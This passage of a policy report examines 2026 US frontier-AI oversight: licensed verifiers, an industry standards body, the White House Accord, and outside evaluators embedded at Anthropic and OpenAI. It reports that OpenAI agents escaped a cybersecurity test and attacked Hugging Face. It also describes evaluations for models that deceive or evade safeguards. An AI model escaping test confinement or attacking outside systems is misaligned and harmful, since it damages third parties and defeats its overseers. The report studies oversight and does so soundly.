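Keller Scholl compares licensed verifiers with the credit rating agencies before 2008 and argues that verifiers would compete for developers' business on speed and cost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff made nearly the same objection in 2025, warning of a "race to the bottom" among verifiers seeking clients. Fathom's design relies on the licence to prevent this. A verifier needs an adequate testing plan to get a licence and can lose the licence if it ignores the plan. Supporters of SB 813 also argued that independent experts could update their tests faster than a government agency could.

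Developers have less reason to favour quick verifiers under the FRONTIER Act than Scholl's argument suggests. Under the first version of SB 813, a developer had no protection from lawsuits until it was certified, so a quick verifier was worth more to it than a thorough one. The FRONTIER Act doesn't make a developer wait for an IVO's approval before releasing a model, and a favourable report gives it no immunity, so it can tolerate a slow verifier. It still has reasons to want a cheap and lenient one, because a harsh report goes to the government and, after redactions, to the public.

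Several clauses limit how lenient an IVO can be. The Under Secretary must find every part of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing it, so an IVO could not openly cut its price by dropping an essential test. The government gets the report at the same time as the developer, which makes it harder for the developer to hide a bad result the way banks could by switching rating agencies. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, although those were random and this power is discretionary.

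The FRONTIER Act's clause on losing a licence is better than the June draft's. Under the draft, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably dangerous, even if the developer had ignored the IVO's warning. The Act makes an exception for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives an IVO that suspects a fault a strong reason to put it in writing.

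The penalties for a bad verifier are weaker. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent its findings, but sets no fine. The main penalty is the loss of its licence, which the Under Secretary may hesitate to impose if Fathom was right that only a handful of organisations are qualified. The bill also bans payment that depends on the result of a yearly compliance audit, but has no such ban for IVOs, whose judgements matter more. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules could add one.

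None of these clauses stops a developer from choosing the IVO reputed to be the most lenient, or from replacing a strict one after its first report, so Scholl's objection still holds on this point. Some IVOs will be more lenient than others even if all of them follow adequate plans, because deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk takes a great deal of judgement. The Under Secretary could address this by assigning IVOs to developers, or at least by requiring developers to get permission before dismissing one. Assignment would be easy to administer with perhaps five licensed IVOs and a similar number of very large developers.

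## The plan for an industry-run AI standards body and the charge that it pre-empts law, July to October 2026

Nine days before members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, the head of Google DeepMind proposed that AI companies pay for a shared inspector under federal supervision. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body without federal supervision, and critics feared that it would take the place of a law.

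### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

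Under his plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier. The developer would hand the model over for review up to 30 days before release. The body would then test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the national security tests. The process would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

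Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers are expensive and large tests need a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to answer to the US government and have a board with an independent majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger grew.

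Defining frontier models by what they can do avoids a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, whose computing threshold would miss a small model that was just as dangerous as a large one. But someone has to run the benchmarks to find out whether a model qualifies, and in the voluntary phase a developer could choose not to. Hassabis expects the prestige of the frontier label to draw developers in. It might, although a company with a dangerous model and a tight schedule would have reason to skip the benchmarks.

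The laboratories would also help to write the first tests. Hassabis recognises the risk that developers will tune their models to tests they know, and wants the body to write secret tests eventually. He does not explain who would decide when the tests were good enough to make compulsory. The thirty days for testing are a maximum, so a laboratory that allowed only two would still comply with the plan.

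The idea was popular with people who rarely agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive supported it and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

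### How the government dropped out

The companies had a commercial reason to want settled rules. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A company that expects to be stopped without warning may well prefer a test whose date and pass mark it knows in advance.

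Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for the same kind of body, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the SEC would have supervised the new body. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already oversees a comparable body for the reliability of the electricity grid, so Kahn overstates the case in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulators. Congress passed statutes to set up both of these arrangements, but no statute gives the SEC power over the testing of AI models. An executive order could therefore probably have created a voluntary body but not compelled laboratories to join it.

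Meanwhile, OpenAI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The breach took place between 11 and 13 July, but Hugging Face did not disclose it until 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents several days later. The breach therefore could not have prompted Hassabis's proposal, for which he had spent months gathering support, but it made the later talks more urgent. It also exposed a gap in his plan, because the agents did their damage during a company's own testing, while the body he proposed would examine models shortly before release.

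The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but it stalled. Stan reports that the order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the news site The Information, says it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both accounts can be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

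On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the industry should slow down. He set out three steps: outside evaluators with permanent, employee-level access to each laboratory, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Hassabis replied that the essay pointed in the right direction and that this was why he had proposed a standards body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing one before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI,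 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### What SAFA would do

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group "without government oversight" and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA is best treated as a plan, because the only source for a claim that it launched in October is a news aggregator and the companies have not announced a launch.

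李 gives the fullest list of SAFA's tasks. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out what each laboratory must do to honour its existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run its own tests, which could duplicate the work of CAISI, the government's testing unit. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up.

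The companies had considered several people to lead the standards body, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list and may no longer be considering some of them.

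Membership is also unsettled. The working group did not expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models (models that anyone can download) at first, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA itself would set. If SAFA started without Meta, it would resemble the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety more than INPO, which every nuclear utility joined.

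The five questions from the boiler example show how much changed between July and September.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | FINRA, with SEC approval | The body, consulting laboratories at first | SAFA, with no government approval |
| Payment | Compulsory members' fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Inspector | FINRA's own staff | The body, with federal agencies | Undecided: outside testers, certified auditors or SAFA's staff |
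| Publication | FINRA publishes disciplinary results | Not specified | Not reported, beyond planned rules for incident reports |
| Punishment | Fines and expulsion, with SEC review | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | No powers reported |

A laboratory that SAFA expelled could keep releasing models, whereas a brokerage that FINRA expels has to close. SAFA could still embarrass the laboratory, and large customers or insurers might insist on certified audits, as the nuclear insurer insisted on INPO's reports. These pressures would depend on SAFA telling people outside the companies what its auditors found, so its rules on publication may matter more than any formal power to punish.

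SAFA would also have no public overseer like the SEC, which was slow to correct the NASD but had the power to do so. If SAFA's founders weakened a standard to suit a product launch, no public authority would have the right to object.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed what the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length, has four layers:

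1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

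The Accord's arrangements are much like those public companies have used for their financial accounts since Enron, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a committee of independent directors. But the Accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB, the public body that inspects the accounting firms. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board.

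The Accord has no legal force of its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Cato Institute argues that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break public promises, which would give the Accord some indirect force. The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor, but would find it much harder to pursue one whose "robust" controls turned out to be poor, because the signatories never defined the word.

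In December the administration and the companies added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These dates are more useful than most of the original text because anyone can see when one is missed. But the companies will probably have hired their auditors before SAFA can certify any, so SAFA would have to judge firms that its own founders already employ.

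The Accord's opening principle is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This is also closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Hassabis's. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and argued that companies should answer for their own products. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which leaves room for SAFA without mentioning it.

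### Why critics expect SAFA to hold off a law

The three laboratories say they want government rules, so the critics' argument cannot rest on the laboratories' stated aims. It rests on what legislators and the public will do once a private scheme exists. The argument has four premises:

1. The scheme reassures people, and public pressure for a law falls.
2. Its standard becomes the normal one, even if it is weak.
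3. It hires the few experts whom a public regulator would need.
4. Legislators who might have acted now have a reason to wait and see how it works.

If all four hold, a law arrives later and demands less, although nobody has voted against it.

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argues mainly from the first and fourth premises, and points to Meta, whose self-governance she thinks was meant to hold off government scrutiny. Senator Bernie Sanders objects to any reliance on voluntary standards. "We need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry," he said at a safety event in Washington, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. His objection would apply even if SAFA had no effect on Congress, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum,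 the laboratories' earlier association, was more cynical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

The first premise has only indirect support. In the experiments on environmental programmes, voluntary schemes made officials and activists less keen on regulation but had little reliable effect on voters. For AI, events in September count against the premise. A week after OpenAI confirmed the plan, more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding international oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. This does not refute the premise, since pressure might have risen even faster without the plan, but it shows that the announcement alone did not calm foreign governments.

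The evidence is better for the second premise, at least for the part about norms, because legislators have copied what companies already do. California's SB 53 turned the laboratories' voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty and let each company keep setting its own thresholds. The Accord's signatories invited something similar when they wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The claim that SAFA's standard will be weak is still a prediction, because SAFA has not published one.

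The third premise is also a prediction, though a plausible one. The reported list of advisers includes the head of METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators, and an adviser to CAISI. CAISI is already fragile. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the unit was thought to have lost influence in fights within the administration. If SAFA paid much more, it could leave the government unable to check SAFA's work. But experts change jobs, and SAFA might train people who later joined a regulator. The harm would come if SAFA and a regulator needed the same few people in the same year.

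The sequence of events weakens the critics' case for the fourth premise. The draft order stalled first, so SAFA did not cause that delay. Its plan to do without the government came afterwards, partly because the White House had told the companies to go first. SAFA could still prolong the delay, because an administration that has told an industry to agree on its own standards can answer any later bill by saying that the industry is nearly finished. Direct evidence for the premise would be a legislator or official who dropped or weakened a measure and gave SAFA or the Accord as the reason.

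### The separate charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but CNA reported that he sees open questions about which companies write the rules, who else has a say and who benefits.

Khan and Sanders fear that the private body will be too lenient with its founders, whereas Gomez fears that its requirements will overburden other companies. Both could happen at once. Suppose that SAFA's tests cost $5 million per model. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on testing one model, but a company with $20 million would spend a quarter. The tests could still be so easy that the larger company's models could not fail them. Gomez competes with the founders and has an interest in making this argument, but the tests could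 overburden smaller companies even if the founders act in good faith. In June, when Amodei proposed strict government rules, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted the same accusation, so the cartel charge can be made against statutes as well as private schemes.

American antitrust law has dealt with this problem before, in the boiler trade. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a boiler safety code that many states have made law. In 1971 an executive of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees. He helped arrange an official-looking letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. SAFA's founders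 would have similar opportunities whenever they advised on which rival models needed more testing.

Agreeing on a test is usually lawful if the process is fair. A 2004 statute limits the damages a standards organisation faces if it is open, balances the interests involved and allows appeals, but it does not protect the companies that take part. Agreeing to slow down is legally much riskier, because an agreement among competitors to release fewer or later products looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

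The laboratories would answer that racing is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that antitrust law does not allow an industry to decide that competition is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress. The laboratories could argue that a narrow, temporary pause after a specific danger appeared is different, but no court has ruled on one.

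Government supervision would also help with the antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed exchanges to fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The law governing FINRA also forbids rules that burden competition unnecessarily. So when SAFA's founders gave up on federal oversight, they lost a source of accountability and the most obvious legal route to the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei both want. Congress could restore that route with an exemption, but an exemption without a supervisor would make Gomez's objection much stronger.

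### What defenders say

The first argument for acting privately is that it would be faster. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Hassabis thought his proposed standards body could open within months. The private plan has since slipped from the end of 2026 to possibly early 2027, but the FRONTIER Act would still need to pass both houses, and officials would then have to write licensing rules and license a verifier.

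The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the laboratories or for a few organisations that test the models, and an industry-funded body could pay them more than the government does. Critics use the same fact in their third premise, but defenders take it to mean that the government could not have staffed an adequate regulator anyway. CAISI's difficulties give the defenders some support, but those difficulties are partly a political choice, because Congress could give the unit more money and a protected director.

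Defenders can also say that nobody in Washington was offering the alternative. The laboratories first sought a body with federal oversight, and the administration did not deliver it. If the choice is between SAFA and nothing, it is irrelevant that a statute would be better. Good evidence supports this argument for the summer of 2026, but it weakens over a longer period because elections change who holds power and the FRONTIER Act gives Congress a text to start from.

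A private standard can also make a law easier to write. After a boiler explosion in 1905 killed dozens of people at a shoe factory in Massachusetts, the state passed its own boiler rules. Other states' rules began to differ, and the mechanical engineers wrote their code partly to give the states a common text. Many states then made the code compulsory. Lawmakers could likewise use SAFA's incident reports and auditor certificates in a later statute. However, the engineers were not mainly a group of the largest boiler makers, and Massachusetts had legislated before they began.

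The companies also say they want binding rules. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and an agency, like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs a lasting American framework and a stronger CAISI, and the company's head of global affairs has called for a federal regulatory body. In December, The National reported that the largest developers were still asking for more oversight. These statements count against the theory that the founders want SAFA in place of a law, but the companies risk little by making them while Congress is inactive. Their positions on particular bills are better evidence, especially on clauses that would cost them money.

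### How long a delay would be worth it

The two sides could agree on every fact above and still disagree about SAFA, because the answer depends on how long a law would otherwise take. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that a private scheme removes a share $a$ of the yearly risk, and a law would remove a larger share $b$. Without the scheme the law arrives in $T$ years. The scheme delays it by a further $d$ years. The public gains $a$ in each year it has the scheme, and loses $b$ in each year that the law is late, so it comes out ahead if

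$$a(T+d) > bd, \quad \text{or} \quad d < \frac{aT}{b-a}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the scheme removes 20% of the risk ($a = 0.2$), a good law would remove 60% ($b = 0.6$), and the law would arrive in three years without the scheme ($T = 3$). The scheme is then worthwhile if it delays the law by less than a year and a half. If the scheme removes only 5% of the risk, the limit falls to about three months. If it removes 20% but the law was only a year away, the limit is six months.

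Critics tend to assume that the scheme is weak and the delay long. Defenders assume that no law was coming soon, which makes $T$ large and almost any scheme worth having. The formula holds the annual risk constant. If the risk is growing, as the laboratories' leaders believe, the formula underestimates the harm from delay because the later years matter more.

A weaker law would do more lasting damage than a late one. Suppose SAFA causes no delay but becomes the template for a law that removes 50% of the risk each year instead of 60%. Three years of the better scheme remove an extra 0.6 of a year's risk in total, but the weaker law removes 0.1 less every year, which cancels that gain after six years.

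SAFA's founders could use its charter to reduce both dangers. They could adopt Bengio's roadmap and add a date after which they would support making the tests compulsory, whether or not they judged the tests ready. They could also publish enough of the results for legislators to see where the standard was too low.

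## Outside evaluators inside the AI laboratories, 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises while they were planning a joint standards body with Google. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, nearly the same access as its own staff. OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

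### What an outsider can add

Defenders of these arrangements argue that a laboratory knows how its unreleased models behave and how often its safeguards fail, while the public sees only what the laboratory chooses to publish. An evaluator who sees the same evidence as the laboratory can check whether the published account is fair. If the company cannot veto the evaluator's conclusions, customers, prosecutors and legislators can act on them, which makes this an example of what Bovens called diagonal accountability.

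Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar argument. Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

Evaluators used to see much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that evaluators often had limited access to models, limited information and little time, which made their work less rigorous. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had piloted informal tests with several companies but did not yet have formal arrangements with any.

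By the spring of 2026 METR had more access to the companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies still had to approve any non-public evidence it used in the public one.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic's February Risk Report concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence supported it, but expected Anthropic to correct the public report and reviewed the planned changes. This is modest but direct evidence that an evaluator without formal powers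 can improve what a company tells the public.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October, a month after Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open in the final negotiations.

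The scheme has three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may criticise these publicly. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the first tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier.

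Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on AI risk.

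The day before the announcement, METR had published its conditions for working with developers. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and the freedom to disclose limits on its access and any redactions. As written, Anthropic's third tier meets most of these conditions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR does not need approval before publishing on risks, incidents and safety practices, and that redactions cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model design.

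### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners, each with a separate task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how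 models work internally, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

The terms are clearest for the fourth partner, Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. The public report cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. At Peach Bottom, INPO's findings had the most effect once they reached the directors, so Transluce's access to the committee could matter more than the restrictions on the public report suggest.

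Apollo's contract has an unusual rule about what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer says that a safety monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently, such as from computer logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms that the statement is accurate. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also makes Apollo depend on OpenAI to confirm the most awkward testimony when Apollo can't verify it independently. OpenAI also picks the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This falls well short of the private interviews METR had asked for.

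| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
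| Other limits on publication | None on conclusions about risk | Staff statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Its view of the redactions | How redactions and refused attestations affect its findings | Requests for access, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the contracts do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports his main point. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its weaker commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention the September pledge.

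OpenAI can reply that this is a first phase. It and Transluce have agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also plans longer engagements. A short pilot is a reasonable way to learn how to protect sensitive systems from visitors. But Altman promised employee-level access, and OpenAI had not provided it by the end of November.

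### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's most revealing work in 2026 was a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research, which it and Anthropic had begun planning well before Amodei's essay. The question matters because a company whose models help to build better models could reach dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR carried out the study between 12 August and 29 October and published the results on 5 November.

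METR's review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed around fifteen employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, computing use, staff numbers and internal surveys. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented", although Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

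METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with clear goals and results that are easy to check. The main statistical evidence was an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Across all developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

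Access to the unreleased models affected conclusions about the pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. This supports the defenders' claim that outsiders need to see what the company sees.

Employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers with caution. Even if they were accurate, faster work by employees may not speed up the improvement of the company's models by as much, because other steps still take time.

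### Matching the company's numbers

Anthropic had already published estimates of its own, and they look lower than METR's. Part of the difference is one of definition. METR's headline figure covers the whole increase in pace, whatever caused it, while Anthropic's August report estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. If $m$ is the current pace relative to the earlier one, and AI accounts for a share $q$ of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to

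$$1 + q(m-1).$$

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. With $m = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, the result is 1.8. If AI accounted for only a bare majority of the increase, the result is just over 1.5. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with METR's figure on either definition. The comparison is rough because AI was already helping researchers during the earlier period, and faster research does not translate exactly into better test scores.

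The August report is a better test of whether an outside check adds anything, because METR read both the public and private versions. Brinsa (2026) compares them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. According to the public version, AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also gave a central estimate just under two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

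The public wording agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out most of the doubt. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An outsider without the private version could not have known this. An evaluator with such access is also well placed to spot the materially false statements that SB 53 prohibits.

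The difference between just under two and just over two also matters for Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at dramatic acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the report, thought Anthropic had since crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A model past that threshold can trigger the policy's requirement for outside review.

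### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the terms of the study let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the version METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk unchanged but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

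The redactions make METR's forecast harder to check than its estimate of past progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though it admitted that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Readers would most want to check that forecast, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's admission that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

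Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

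McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a careless competitor. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its commercial lead, and nobody outside the company and METR can tell which reason applied to a given passage. METR had assessed Anthropic's redactions before, in a spring review of the company's report on sabotage risks, for which it read the unredacted text and applied four criteria (METR, 2026). Giving a public authority a confidential copy, as the FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to do, would provide another check without helping competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could subpoena Anthropic.

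McCandlish stressed that the study was separate from the embedded scheme, so the heavy redactions did not break the terms Anthropic announced in October. The company can remove less under those terms, but how much less depends on how it interprets them, because information about training methods may also reveal how a model is built.

The study is a limited test of METR's freedom to publish bad news, because its findings may have suited Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's criticisms of the February and August reports are better evidence, because they reflected badly on the company.

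### How independent is METR?

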